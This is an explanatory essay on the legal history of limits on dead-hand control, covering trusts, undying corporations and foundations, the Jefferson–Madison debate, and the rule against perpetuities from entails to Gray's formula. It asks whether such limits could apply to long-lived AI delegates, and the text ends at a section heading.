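# Legal limits on control by the dead and by institutions that never die, and whether they could bound lasting AI delegates

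## What is control by the dead, and what is an undying institution?

Dead-hand control is the power a person keeps after death, over property or other people, through instructions left behind. The phrase translates *mortmain*, an Old French word for land held by a monastery or some other body that never dies. Dead owners and undying institutions pose related problems, since either can tie up property on terms that nobody now alive chose. English kings, judges and parliaments have been restricting both for about eight centuries.

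### A farm left in trust

Suppose Anna owns a dairy farm and dies in 2026. Her son Ben is 30 and has no children, and he may never have any. Anna's will leaves the farm to her lawyer, David, who must keep it as a dairy farm, pay the profits to Ben for as long as Ben lives, and then hand the land to the first of Ben's children to reach 21.

Anna's will creates a trust, an arrangement in which one person holds property for others on terms set by the trust's maker. Anna is the settlor, David is the trustee, and Ben and the future grandchild are the beneficiaries. The treaty definition in the schedule to the UK's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* (1987) includes the same roles and also covers trusts for "a specified purpose" with no named beneficiary. David legally owns the farm but may not treat it as his own. The HCCH, the Hague organisation responsible for the treaty, says the most characteristic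 features of a trust are that the property is a separate fund and that the trustee is legally responsible for it.

David's death would not end the arrangement, because another trustee would take over. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Uniform Trust Code* and the Utah Code's *Definitions for title* (in its May 2026 wording) both define "trustee" to include a successor trustee. Both also count anyone with a present or future interest, "vested or contingent", as a beneficiary.

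Ben's right to the profits starts at once. His eldest child's right is a future interest, a right to property that will or may take effect only later. A future interest vests when it is certain who owns it and no condition remains to be met. Suppose Ben has a daughter, Clara, in 2036. Her interest is contingent at first, since she may not live to 21. It vests on her 21st birthday in 2057, but she cannot move in yet because her father is alive and the profits are his. Clara's right is "vested in interest" from 2057 and "vested in possession" once Ben dies, in the terms used in the glossary of the UK Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009).

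If Clara dies at 40, before her father, the farm is part of what she leaves to her heirs. If she dies at 20, she has nothing to leave, and the gift of the farm then depends on a younger brother or sister turning 21.

Suppose instead that Ben dies in 2080 and Clara takes the land. She can now sell the cows. Unless the family found a way to end the trust early, Anna's will has governed the farm for 54 years, and for the first 31 of them nobody knew for certain who would own it next. English judges used the rule against perpetuities to limit how long that uncertainty could last, and the maximum they allowed is called the perpetuity period.

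Dead-hand control can be power over people as well as things, because a settlor can attach conditions to a gift that depend on how the recipients live. In one of the ministry's examples, trustees hold a piano for someone's grandchildren, who share it equally unless any of them qualifies as a solicitor before turning 30. If one does, the piano goes to a charity and all the grandchildren lose the gift. In another example, X gives Y a house on condition that Y never marries.

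### Why a monastery, a company and a foundation do not die

A natural person's ownership ends at death, which makes it hard to keep property devoted to a purpose that outlasts its owner. William Blackstone, the English jurist, gave an example in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). If twenty unconnected scholars hold land for the support of learning, they can keep it for that use only by drawing up a new transfer every time one of them dies or leaves. Once the Crown incorporates them, the law treats all the members, past, present and future, as one person, "a person that never dies", much as the Thames stays the same river while its water changes.

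Lawyers call this perpetual succession. It rests on a corporation's ordinary powers to own land and sue in its own name, and on its members' power to elect replacements for those who die or leave. Blackstone thought it useful even for a body with only one member. A parish priest held the church's land as a "corporation sole". For this purpose, the law treated him and a predecessor from seven centuries earlier as the same person, so the land passed to the next priest and the dead one's heirs and creditors could not claim it.

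American judges adopted the idea. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall listed "immortality" and "individuality" among the most important properties of a corporation. According to Pollman's *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty*, perpetual succession was one reason the corporate form became popular in the nineteenth-century United States. Another was capital lock-in, which means that investors cannot simply withdraw their money from the firm.

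A monastery, a trading company and a charitable foundation have different purposes, but all are undying in the sense that their rights survive the death of any individual, including the founder. New monks take vows, shares change hands, and trustees appoint other trustees. For example, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie set up Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, in 1911 under a charter from New York State, the grant that created the corporation and set its powers. Carnegie was its first president and died in 1919. By the time the foundation published *The Carnegie Trusts and Institutions* (2007), eleven people had succeeded him as president, and its endowment had grown from about $135 million to more than $2 billion, after some $2 billion in spending.

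These bodies differ in how far the founder can keep directing them. Blackstone noted that the founder of a college or hospital could lay down statutes that its members had to obey, whereas a civil corporation, such as a trading company, was bound only by the general law and its own by-laws. A college may therefore be an undying institution that must still follow a dead founder's instructions.

Perpetual succession means that an institution has no natural lifespan, but it can still close for other reasons. In *Letters to Andrew Carnegie*, a report on the family legacy, Carnegie's great-grandson Thomson counts two closures among the Carnegie foundations that existed in 1919. The German Hero Fund shut in 1937, and the French one decided in 2011 to close and put its endowment into a Fulbright scholarship.

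### Instructions, institutions and agents

Lasting control comes in three forms, and what separates them is who, if anyone, can adapt it when circumstances change.

Fixed instructions cannot adapt to new circumstances. If people stop drinking milk in 2050, Anna's will still requires a dairy farm, and David must either obey it or ask a court for help. Living people have to make any changes. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Immortality and the Law*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Ray Madoff, describes a Massachusetts trust that helped "young men" who wanted to study law. A trial judge ruled that the phrase included young women, and the state's highest court upheld the ruling because it found the words ambiguous in the context of the whole document.

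An institution that renews its own members does better, because each generation of officers can reconsider earlier decisions. Carnegie wrote to the first trustees of Carnegie Corporation that "no wise man will bind Trustees forever to certain paths, causes or institutions", and gave them full authority to change policy. Early grants followed Carnegie's own giving and paid for library buildings and church organs, but trustees later used that authority to fund African universities and the television programme *Sesame Street*. At a sister body, the Carnegie UK Trust, trustees serve for at most eleven years, so turnover does not depend on deaths. In 2003 its trustees decided to close grant programmes that had run for some nine decades and to turn the trust into a think tank.

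Carnegie's peace foundation, now the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows how much interpretation a permanent purpose can require. Its trustees were to hasten the abolition of war. *Carnegie's Millions* (New Zealand Herald, 1911) reported that the foundation was to be perpetual, and that once the world was at peace its income would go towards ending the "next most degrading evil or evils". Carnegie left the trustees and their successors to decide when war was over and which evil came next, and the original trustees all died without having to make either decision.

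Every replacement also weakens the founder's control. New trustees bring their own convictions, and the founder has no say in who they are after the first few rounds of appointments. Blackstone wrote that corporations, because they consist of individuals "subject to human frailties", may stray from their purpose as private persons do, so the law provided official visitors to inspect and correct them. An institution run by mortals can therefore adapt, but for the same reason it can also drift from its purpose.

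The remaining form is an agent that keeps interpreting a purpose and acting on it. Human agents already do this, but they age and die. An AI delegate is an AI system with standing authority to decide or act for a principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Its mandate is that authority, together with its purposes and limits. Anna might have given such a system a mandate to run the farm for the good of her descendants, with power to hire, borrow, change the crop and decide how much each grandchild receives, though a court might not recognise that authority after her death. When the market for milk collapses, the delegate can replant within the season, which the will did not allow. In 2126 it could still be pursuing Anna's purposes as it understands them, without a successor ever taking office.

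That combination is new. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, lists "aging and death" among the past sources of instability and treats preserving information and executing intentions as separate problems. A will preserves information fairly well, since Anna's words will be as legible in 2126 as they are today. But carrying them out intelligently has always required living people, who are eventually replaced. An AI delegate might both preserve her words and carry them out intelligently.

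An AI delegate might not carry out a mandate unchanged indefinitely, because software has its own kinds of turnover. The developer may retire the model, a newer one may interpret the same mandate differently, and someone has to keep paying for the computers. But none of this depends on how long a person lives, and an owner who wanted continuity would have good reason to guard against it.

### What a limit can restrict

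Lawmakers can curb lasting control by limiting how long it runs, how much it covers, how fast it grows, or how hard it is to change. A limit on one may not affect the others.

Duration is the most obvious thing to limit, though many time limits restrict it only indirectly. In England and Wales, future interests in most new trusts must now vest within 125 years. This sets a deadline for settling who owns what, and the Ministry of Justice notes that it also limits the life of a trust "in effect". The limit on a trust to maintain a gravestone, for instance, is direct: the trust may run only for the length of a life in being (the lifetime of someone alive when the gift takes effect) plus 21 years, or for 21 years if no such life is relevant. Some places set no end date, so the perpetual trusts that *From Here to Eternity* criticises can run for ever, typically for whichever of the settlor's descendants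 are alive at the time.

The law can limit how much an institution holds without setting a time limit. In Blackstone's day, the mortmain statutes required an English corporation to get a licence from the king before it could buy land. A college subject to that rule could last forever, but it needed permission to buy more land.

A small fund becomes a large one if nobody spends the income. Lawyers use the term "accumulation" for adding income to capital. At 5 per cent a year, before tax and inflation, £10,000 left to accumulate becomes about £28,000 after 21 years and about £1.3 million after a century. English charities may generally accumulate income for no more than 21 years, unless the trust document ties the period to the settlor's lifetime instead.

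Arrangements also differ in their resistance to change, meaning how hard it is for the living to alter the terms. Resistance can be very low. Maine's code defines the "terms of a trust" as what the settlor intended, except where a trustee acting lawfully, a court order or an out-of-court settlement has since changed the provisions. Madoff and the historian Lawrence Friedman agree that charitable trusts can last indefinitely, but they disagree about how much of the donor's intent survives in practice. Madoff argues that these trusts give donors a form of immortality, because they can last for ever and the law concentrates on enforcing what the donor wanted. Friedman, whose essay *Immortal Longings* (2023) Adam Hirsch reviewed for Jotwell in 2025, thinks the quest for immortality is futile. On this account, judges are so ready to rewrite outdated charitable terms that only the founder's name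 survives in the long run.

Parliament treated several of these targets separately in the 2009 Act. It set the 125-year period for vesting, abolished the old limits on accumulation for private trusts, kept a 21-year limit for charities, and left the rule on gravestone trusts unchanged. The same choices would arise for an AI delegate. A delegate with a ten-year term and a mandate nobody can amend poses a different problem from one that runs indefinitely but takes new instructions from the principal's heirs.

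## Why limit control that outlasts a life, and why not?

Anna has considerable power if she can choose who gets her farm when she dies. Adam Smith, lecturing in the 1760s, thought this power "nothing" compared with the power to go on choosing "to the end of the world". Hirsch and Wang (1992) open *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* with that remark and sort the positions that later writers took. Some hold that the dead have ceased to exist and so deserve no deference. Others hold that anyone free to consume property while alive must also be free to control it for ever. The rule against perpetuities falls between these positions, close to the "fair balance" that the property scholar Lewis Simes wanted between the wishes of one generation and those of the next.

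### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote that nobody on either side of the Atlantic had yet asked whether one generation may bind another. He thought he could prove that it may not.

Jefferson started from the premise "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take its produce without owning it outright. In his view, when a man dies his land returns to society, and his children or creditors can receive it only under society's laws, not by natural right. So nobody has a natural right to load land with debts for later holders to pay. Otherwise a man could use up several generations' worth of produce in his lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Sloan (1993) points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that the premise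 was already a cliché by then. Jefferson went on to derive a number of years from it.

He first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. He chose 34 years because it was the average remaining life of a 21-year-old in the mortality tables. At 21 they may bind themselves and their land for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. When they die, the next generation takes the land free of debt.

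Real people are born and die every day, so Jefferson replaced the shrinking term with a constant one, which runs from the date of the debt or law until most of the adults alive on that date have died. To calculate its length, he used the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people are born each year and die at those ages. That society would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of everyone alive on a given day would be dead in 24 years and 8 months. Jefferson counted only the adults, because children do not make laws or contract debts. Half of the adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

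Jefferson concluded that no nation could validly borrow for longer than 19 years. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", paying nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent of the original sum every year for ever. (This equals 5 per cent interest on the debt once 19 years of unpaid interest have been added to it.) The next generation, he argued, would owe Genoa nothing. He thought constitutions and laws also expired after 19 years. In his view, a legislature could give land to churches, hospitals or colleges only for its own time, and a later one could take the land back without owing compensation, though it might pay some out of generosity.

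The rounding matters little, but the calculation assumes that every adult alive at the start agreed, so nineteen years is how long a unanimous decision would keep the support of a living majority. Suppose instead that only 60 per cent of them voted for a law, and that supporters and opponents die at the same rate. Once a sixth of the original voters have died, the surviving supporters make up less than half of all adults. On Buffon's figures, that takes five or six years. A law passed by a single vote would lose its majority almost at once.

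Jefferson's arithmetic has held up less well than his answer to an obvious objection, that laws need not expire because the living can repeal any they dislike. He replied that majorities often cannot get their way, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. Automatic expiry makes a law's supporters act to keep it, rather than leaving its opponents to overcome all those obstacles to repeal it.

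### Madison's reply

James Madison, then a member of the first US Congress, called the idea "a great one" in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) but argued against most of it. His doubts were partly about principle and partly about what would happen each time the 19 years ran out.

On principle, Madison argued that nature gives the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead have cleared, drained and built on it, and anyone who benefits from those improvements owes something in return. The living can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to the improvements. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* sets Madison's argument beside a passage by Thomas Paine, the revolutionary pamphleteer, who made the same distinction between land and improvements for a different purpose. Paine held that landowners were entitled to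 the value of the improvements but owed the community rent for the ground.

Madison said much the same about debts. A war that repels a conquest benefits many later generations, he argued, and 19 years may be too short a time to pay for it. His only condition was that the living never owe more than the dead advanced to them. On this view the dead have a claim on the living, but a limited one. If Anna drained the fields and built the milking parlour, her descendants have reason to respect her wishes up to the value of that work. If the parlour wears out in forty years, it is hard to see how building it could justify an instruction that lasts for four hundred.

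His practical objections were that a constitution with an expiry date might leave a country with no government, and that frequent revision would breed factions and weaken the respect that institutions gain with age. Unless the legislature renewed ordinary laws before they expired, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, people would work less steadily, and the shrewd would profit at everyone else's expense.

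These are serious objections to letting a whole legal system expire, but they are much weaker against a time limit on private trusts. When Anna's trust ends, the courts stay open and Clara owns a farm. Jefferson himself noted that when an individual dies, the laws of their society determine what happens next, but no higher authority does the same for a whole society.

Madison argued that one generation's laws can bind the next through tacit consent, the idea that people who do not object to a law have accepted it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would fail, since each person reaching adulthood would have to agree to it expressly. That seems right, but silence is good evidence of consent only where objecting could achieve something. The obstacles to repeal that Jefferson listed are also reasons why people might put up with a law they do not accept. Clara's silence about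 the dairy clause is even weaker evidence of consent, because she had no power to change the clause.

Madison accepted the principle in part. He said he would gladly see Congress announce it as "a salutary curb on the living generation" to keep it from burdening its successors.

### What founders cannot know, and what their successors forget

Three decades earlier, the French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot had attacked endowed charities without relying on natural rights. According to *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs*, his only test was public utility. In *Foundation*, an article for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, Turgot (1757) defined a founder as someone who wants his will to take effect for ever, and asked how anyone could know enough to deserve that.

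Turgot argued that even well-meant gifts can backfire. Some charities for repentant women required proof of a debauched life before admitting them. He found poverty most widespread in Spain and parts of Italy, where free relief was most plentiful, and he blamed the relief for rewarding idleness. He offered only travellers' reports as evidence, and the causation could easily run the other way, since poor places attract alms. His claim that foundations outlast their purpose is more secure. The wars in Palestine led to countless foundations that had no use once the wars ended, and leper hospitals remained all over Europe long after leprosy had become almost unknown there.

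Money also loses value. A gift of one pound a year was once worth twelve ounces of silver. By Turgot's time a pound contained less than a seventy-third of that, and silver bought only a third of what it had before Europeans reached America. The gift therefore had less than a two-hundredth of its original purchasing power. Turgot complained that a hospital in this position got rid of beds and kept its chaplains.

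He also thought a founder could not pass on zeal to the people who later run the foundation. A first-time visitor to a hospital ward is horrified, while the staff, used to the patients' groans, gossip. Because their income is guaranteed, they don't have to work hard to earn it. Inspectors become just as idle and need inspectors of their own. He thought reforming an old foundation was also harder than starting a new one, and that useless foundations piled up.

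Modern foundations do drift from their founders' purposes, though not always into idleness. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* complains that the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, which the financier Ian Fairbairn created in 1961, has moved from its early support for market-oriented economic research to prioritizing nature, racial and migrant justice, and climate action. Whether this is betrayal or adaptation, it complicates Turgot's case, because a founder no longer controls very much once trustees lose sight of his purpose. Turgot's worst case is a foundation that keeps its income and rules after everyone has forgotten what they were for.

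For temporary needs, Turgot preferred voluntary subscriptions, which stop when donors see waste or the need has passed. He also claimed that the state had an "incontestable right" to redirect or abolish old foundations. He wrote that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tombstone, people would have had to knock them down to find land to farm.

John Stuart Mill developed the argument in an 1833 essay on corporate and church property. According to *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a critical blog essay, Mill generalised an old argument for seizing monastic wealth and extended it to the Church of England, though he accepted endowments as long as the state could always redirect them to new uses. The critic objects that Mill's opponents were living clergymen who depended on the money. On this view, a power to redirect endowments transfers control from some living people to others, and would let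 whichever party was in office seize Harvard's endowment.

That objection is strong for charities, because no private owner is waiting to take over when the founder's control ends. France shows how far the power can go. One history is titled *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017). The objection is weaker for family trusts, because a limit on Anna's trust gives the farm to Clara and politicians gain nothing.

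Mill later wanted to restrain the state as well. The Spectator reported in April 1869 that he would leave every lawful educational endowment free from public interference for 50 to 100 years, so that each experiment had a fair trial. The period proposed in a bill then under discussion was 30 years. Mill's proposal has an advantage over Jefferson's because it ties the length of control to the time needed to test a founder's idea.

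### Do the dead have interests?

Paine called rule by the dead "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, the philosopher Lam (2019) asks why we object to such rule in politics but not over money. Almost everyone would object to a law that let people write a "perpetual vote" into their wills, so that the government cast their ballots for a chosen party in every future election. The dead neither gain nor suffer from what governments do, and they cannot learn about new technology or changes in population and morals. Lam argues that the same reasons apply to wealth.

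His examples show how dead donors' terms burden the living. In New York, the philanthropist Joan Weill offered $20 million to rescue Paul Smith's College from insolvency if it added her name to its own. Smith had left the land decades earlier on terms that conflicted with the change, and the courts upheld those terms. Weill's gift also came with a condition, so the college was choosing between two donors' wishes. Other donors have used charitable trusts to create a park for white people only and a professorship in parapsychology.

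Lam concludes that the dead have no rights. He argues that the interests of living people can explain whatever we seem to owe the dead. Other philosophers, including Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher, believe that an event after death can harm the person who died. For example, if a rival destroys Anna's life's work the day after her funeral, it is at least natural to say that things have gone badly for her.

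The dispute may matter less to the law than it seems to. Living people care what happens after they die, and they would lose something if they knew nobody would follow their wills, so Lam's own test gives wills some weight. And even if the dead do have interests, those interests do not necessarily outweigh everyone else's forever.

The comparison with voting also has a weakness, because the farm was Anna's to give away and a vote in the 2080 election never was. Locke and Grotius both thought that people had a natural right to bequeath what they owned, once they had met their duties to dependants. But as Hirsch and Wang note, the philosopher William Paley replied that this right could cover only what a person had made, which excludes land.

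The settlor's ignorance of the future is a better reason for limits, and it affects some instructions much more than others. Hirsch and Wang criticise the rule against perpetuities for measuring only how long control lasts. They distinguish control over how people use property, how trustees invest it and who receives it, and they separate fixed shares from shares that someone can adjust later. Anna's order to keep cows depends on a forecast of the milk market. Her gift to Ben's eldest surviving child depends on a guess about a person she has never met. If she had let David divide the profits according to need, she would have had to predict much less. A single time limit treats all these instructions alike. The traditional perpetuity period does take some account of ignorance, because most of its length depends on the lives of people alive when the gift takes effect, whom the settlor could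 have known.

### Whose freedom, and whose money?

Defenders of long control often appeal to freedom. Mill himself, in his *Principles of Political Economy*, defined property as the exclusive right to dispose of what one has produced, or received by gift or fair agreement. A right to receive gifts implies that someone may make them, and defenders can then ask why Anna, if she may give the farm outright, may not give it with conditions.

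A donor's conditions on a gift reduce the freedom of whoever receives it. Alexander (1985), in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century*, argues that judges must protect either the donor's freedom or the recipient's, and that liberal property law offers no objective way to choose. That may be true of a single gift between two living people, but the two sides are less evenly matched over several generations, because a perpetual condition protects one donor's freedom by limiting that of every later holder.

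A different worry is that long control keeps property away from people who would use it better. This was a serious problem with the fee tail, an old form of landholding that passed an estate down a fixed family line. Lam says newly rich families resented the fee tail when they wanted to buy land, then found it attractive once they owned some. The problem is smaller with modern trusts because trustees can usually sell shares and buy others, so the capital circulates even though the right to benefit from it stays in the family.

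Concentrated wealth is the more pressing concern. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, compares perpetual trusts to the fee tail and calls them a fast-growing, "vastly underreported problem". Lam adds that these trusts can shelter money from taxes, creditors and divorcing spouses. If a beneficiary crashes a car into a city building, the city may be unable to collect from the trust, because the beneficiary does not own its assets.

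How concentrated the money stays depends on growth, spending and the number of heirs. Suppose each descendant has two children and generations are thirty years apart. The number of heirs doubles every generation, to 1,024 in the tenth. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and spends nothing grows more than fourfold in thirty years, so each heir's share more than doubles. If the trustees pay out three of those five percentage points, the fund grows by only about 80 per cent and each share slowly shrinks. Letting a fund last longer therefore increases each heir's share only if the fund grows faster than the number of heirs.

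### The case for long control

One defence is that people work and save partly for their heirs. Hirsch and Wang cite the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman for the view that each generation has a right to start equal, but even he allows society to give up that right to encourage the previous generation to produce and save. This argument supports inheritance far better than perpetuity. Anna might work harder to provide for Ben and Clara, but she probably wouldn't work less if she learned that her wishes would lapse in 2151.

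Some projects need to last longer than a lifetime. *Perpetual Foundations* gives the example of the Bridge House Estates, a fund founded in 1282 to maintain bridges in the City of London. It still does, and under revised terms it also supports other projects that benefit London. Bridges need repair in every century, and if the fund had been forced to close after 19 years, each generation would have had to raise the money again. Choosing this purpose also took little foresight, since people would want to cross the Thames whatever else changed.

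Long control can also protect later beneficiaries from earlier ones. If Anna had left the farm to Ben outright, he could have sold it and spent the money before Clara was born. The trust lets him take the profits but keeps the land for her. Jefferson's own premise supports this arrangement. He feared that one generation would consume what belonged to the next, and usufruct has never included a right to destroy the property. So his principle limits the living as well as the dead, but it doesn't justify Anna's insistence that the farm keep cows.

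The fullest recent defence is Fein's *A Defense of Perpetual Trusts* (*ACTEC Law Journal*, 2022). Fein concedes that dynasty trusts are unsavoury and exploit a tax loophole, but argues that critics have ignored every other kind of perpetual trust. Private foundations and stewardship trusts, which can hold a business for a stated purpose, once needed special permission from legislatures to last for ever. Now that many American states have repealed the rule against perpetuities, anyone can try a new form, and Fein expects useful ones to appear, such as one he calls the Ancestor Trust.

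The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential statements of the law, disagrees. It declared the movement towards perpetual trusts ill advised, according to *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010). Fein's examples show that some perpetual trusts are worth having, but legislatures had already allowed foundations and stewardship trusts without repealing the general rule. The case for repeal therefore depends on useful trusts that nobody has yet invented, and their benefits would have to outweigh the harm from the dynasty trusts that repeal also allows.

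### If Anna had never died

Some of these arguments depend on Anna's death. To see which, suppose she is 150, healthy and still running the farm, and that neither her family nor a court can remove her.

She now has interests, so Lam's denial of rights to the dead does not apply to her, and Jefferson's rule that land returns to society at death never takes effect. She lives with the results of her decisions. If people stop drinking milk, she can notice and sell the herd, so the objection that settlors cannot foresee the future is much weaker, though she may still judge badly. Turgot's point about fading zeal assumes that others have taken over from the founder, which has not happened here.

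The arguments about consent, wealth and removal still apply. Ben and Clara live under decisions they did not make and cannot reverse. Her fortune can keep growing, and whoever profits from her management has a reason to defend it. Turgot's view that a private body should not outlast its usefulness applies as well to a living manager who cannot be dismissed as to a leper hospital. Jefferson's case for expiry over repeal applies even more strongly here, because her family has no power of repeal.

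Madison's defence of continuity also applies to Anna. She may still be improving the land, which strengthens her claim to direct it, and removing her suddenly could do damage. But her family's silence cannot count as consent when objecting would change nothing. Death eventually ends an ordinary owner's control, without anyone having to prove misconduct or win a vote. If Anna cannot die, someone has to set an end date in advance or gain the power to remove her.

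## How does the rule against perpetuities work?

Between 1682 and 1833, English judges settled the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long ownership may stay uncertain. Landowners had been trying since the thirteenth century to keep estates in one family forever, and their earlier devices explain much of the rule's odd form.

### Entails, and the lawsuit that broke them

A medieval landowner might give a farm to a married couple and their descendants, on condition that it came back to him or his heirs if the line died out. Courts let the couple sell the farm once they had a child, which could leave both the child and the giver with nothing. Parliament stopped this with *The Statute of Westminster the Second (De Donis Conditionalibus) 1285*. From then on the giver's written wishes prevailed, and the couple had "no Power to aliene the Land"; that is, they could not transfer it to anyone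 else.

The result was the fee tail, or entail. Each holder had the farm for life, and at his death it passed to his eldest child, usually a son. A holder could sell the land only for his own lifetime, and when he died his heir could evict the buyer. According to Cronan, families held much of England's land this way by the fifteenth century. Entailed land was hard to mortgage because a lender could lose the security when the borrower died. Holders also had little reason to pay for improvements that would outlast them.

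Judges could not repeal the statute, but they let landholders defeat it with a sham lawsuit called the common recovery. Suppose Walter holds a farm in tail and wants to sell it. He arranges for a friend to sue him, claiming a better title to the land. Walter tells the court that a third man guaranteed his title and must defend it. The third man loses the case, and the court awards the farm to the friend in fee simple, meaning full ownership with the right to sell. It also orders the third man to compensate Walter's heirs with land of equal value, but he owns no land. The friend then transfers the farm back to Walter, free of the entail.

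Everyone in court knew the lawsuit was a sham, but the judges approved the device in *Taltarum's Case* (1472), and an entail then lasted only until some holder wanted to end it. The device survived until 1833, when Parliament let holders break an entail by a simpler procedure.

Landowners tried to get around the recovery by changing how they worded their grants. Some added a clause saying that any holder who attempted a recovery would immediately lose the land, but judges refused to enforce it. Others avoided entails and left land to a son for life, then to a grandson for life, then to a great-grandson, and so on through later generations. The courts restricted that scheme in 1585.

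### The strict settlement

Seventeenth-century lawyers eventually found an arrangement the courts would uphold. It relied on the rule that a child cannot transfer land, which keeps an entail safe while the person entitled to it is under 21 or not yet born. The Ames Foundation's *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style*, an outline for a Harvard legal history course, describes the steps.

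A father has the estate for life, and his son William, who has just turned 21, is next in line under an entail. Together they transfer the estate to the family solicitor, who breaks the entail and briefly owns the whole estate. The solicitor then grants it back as a series of successive interests. The father has it for life, and then his widow. Trustees take it next, typically for ten years, to pay the father's debts and provide for the younger children. William then has it, but only for life, and after him his eldest son, who is not yet born, will hold it in tail. Other trustees protect the unborn son's interest in case William tries to destroy it.

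William now cannot sell the estate because he has only a life interest, and his son cannot sell it until he turns 21. At that age the son probably wants money, perhaps for a social season in London. His father agrees to provide it if they first visit the solicitor and repeat the whole procedure for the benefit of the next unborn son.

A strict settlement therefore tied up land for only one generation at a time, and the family had to renew it. Each heir gave up his chance of full ownership later in return for an income now. Many families kept renewing, and strict settlements stayed popular until taxes rose steeply after the Second World War. The arrangement could break down if the father died before his son came of age, since there might then be nobody to press the son to sign a renewal.

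Siegel points out in *John Chipman Gray, Legal Formalism, and the Transformation of Perpetuities Law* (1982) that settlements of this kind could control land until the present generation had died and the next had come of age. Judges later adopted almost the same period as a general limit.

### The Duke of Norfolk's Case

The common recovery could not destroy every future interest. In *Pells v. Brown* (1620), a will gave land to one man but provided that it would go to another if the first died childless while the second was alive. The first man went through a recovery, and the judges held that the second man's interest survived it. If no living holder could destroy such an interest, people could use one to control land for ever unless the courts found another way to limit it, and the obvious way was a time limit.

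The question became pressing because of an arrangement in the Howard family. In 1647 the Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapacitated and unlikely to marry, so the earldom would probably pass in time to the second son, Henry. The earl wanted Henry to have the income from the barony of Greystoke until then. After that, Henry would no longer need Greystoke, and it was to go to the fourth son, Charles.

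The earl's lawyer, Orlando Bridgeman, put Greystoke into a 200-year lease held by trustees, who were to pay the profits to Henry and his male descendants. But if Thomas died without a son during Henry's lifetime, and the earldom came to Henry, the profits would shift to Charles and his male descendants, and after them to the younger brothers in turn.

Thomas died childless in 1677. Henry, who had become Duke of Norfolk and Earl of Arundel, kept Greystoke anyway. He went through a common recovery and persuaded the trustee to transfer the lease to him. Charles sued in the Court of Chancery, which enforced trusts.

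The three chief judges who sat with the Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, all thought the gift to Charles was void, but Nottingham decided in Charles's favour. In *The Arguments of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*, printed in 1685, he defined a perpetuity as a settlement with later interests that the present holder has no power to destroy. Nottingham said such settlements "fight against God" because they claim a permanence that human affairs do not have. He thought Charles's interest was different, since everyone would know by the end of Henry's life whether it had taken effect. An owner, he thought, ought to be able to provide for events in his own family "within his view and prospect". He agreed with the other judges that the gifts to the younger brothers were void, because they depended on Charles's male line dying out, which might take centuries.

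Nottingham asked himself whether, if one lifetime was acceptable, a gift could also depend on something happening within 21 years, or 100, or "while Westminster-Hall stands". He answered that he would stop wherever any "visible inconvenience" appeared. This was little help to a lawyer drafting a will, though it may have been a sensible way to decide the case in front of him.

Nottingham died in 1682. His successor, Francis North, was one of the three chief judges who had disagreed with him, and he reversed the decision. The House of Lords restored it on 19 June 1685.

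The case's immediate effect was to give landowners more control, as both the Ames Foundation and Siegel observe, although lawyers remember it as the origin of a limit on control by the dead. The common-law judges had been striking down interests like Charles's, and Nottingham allowed them for the length of a life.

Later judges replaced the "visible inconvenience" test with a fixed time limit. *Stanley v. Leigh* (1732) allowed existing lives and a short, reasonable time afterwards. *Stephens v. Stephens* (1736) allowed for a beneficiary's childhood, up to the age of 21. In *Cadell v. Palmer* (1833), the House of Lords confirmed a flat 21 years, whether or not a child was involved, plus extra months if a beneficiary was still in the womb.

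### Gray's formula

For most of the nineteenth century, this was one of several rules against perpetuities, each for a different kind of interest. John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, argued in an 1886 treatise that a single rule should cover nearly all kinds of interest, and courts in America and England largely followed him. In his classic wording, an interest is valid only if it "must vest, if at all", no later than 21 years after the end of "some life in being" when the interest was created.

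It must be certain from the start that the interest will either vest or fail for good within 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect. The words "if at all" cover failure, so an interest that will probably never vest is still valid, provided everyone will know by the deadline.

Because the interest "must" vest in time, it is void from the beginning if any possible course of events, however unlikely, would make it vest too late. Gray regarded this strictness as a virtue. He wrote that no part of the law had reasoning "so mathematical in its character", and that none had "so small a human element".

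A lawyer can apply the formula in four steps:

1. List the interests the gift creates, and set aside any that have already vested.
2. For each of the others, work out what has to happen before it vests.
3. Find the people alive when the gift takes effect whose lives set a limit on when that can happen. For a will, the relevant date is the day the settlor dies.
4. Look for any possible story in which the interest is still undecided 21 years after the last of those people has died. If there is one, the interest is void.

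For the last step, it helps to imagine that a new child joins the family shortly after the settlor's death, and then everyone who was alive when the settlor died dies too. If the gift could still be in doubt 21 years after those deaths, it fails.

### Three gifts

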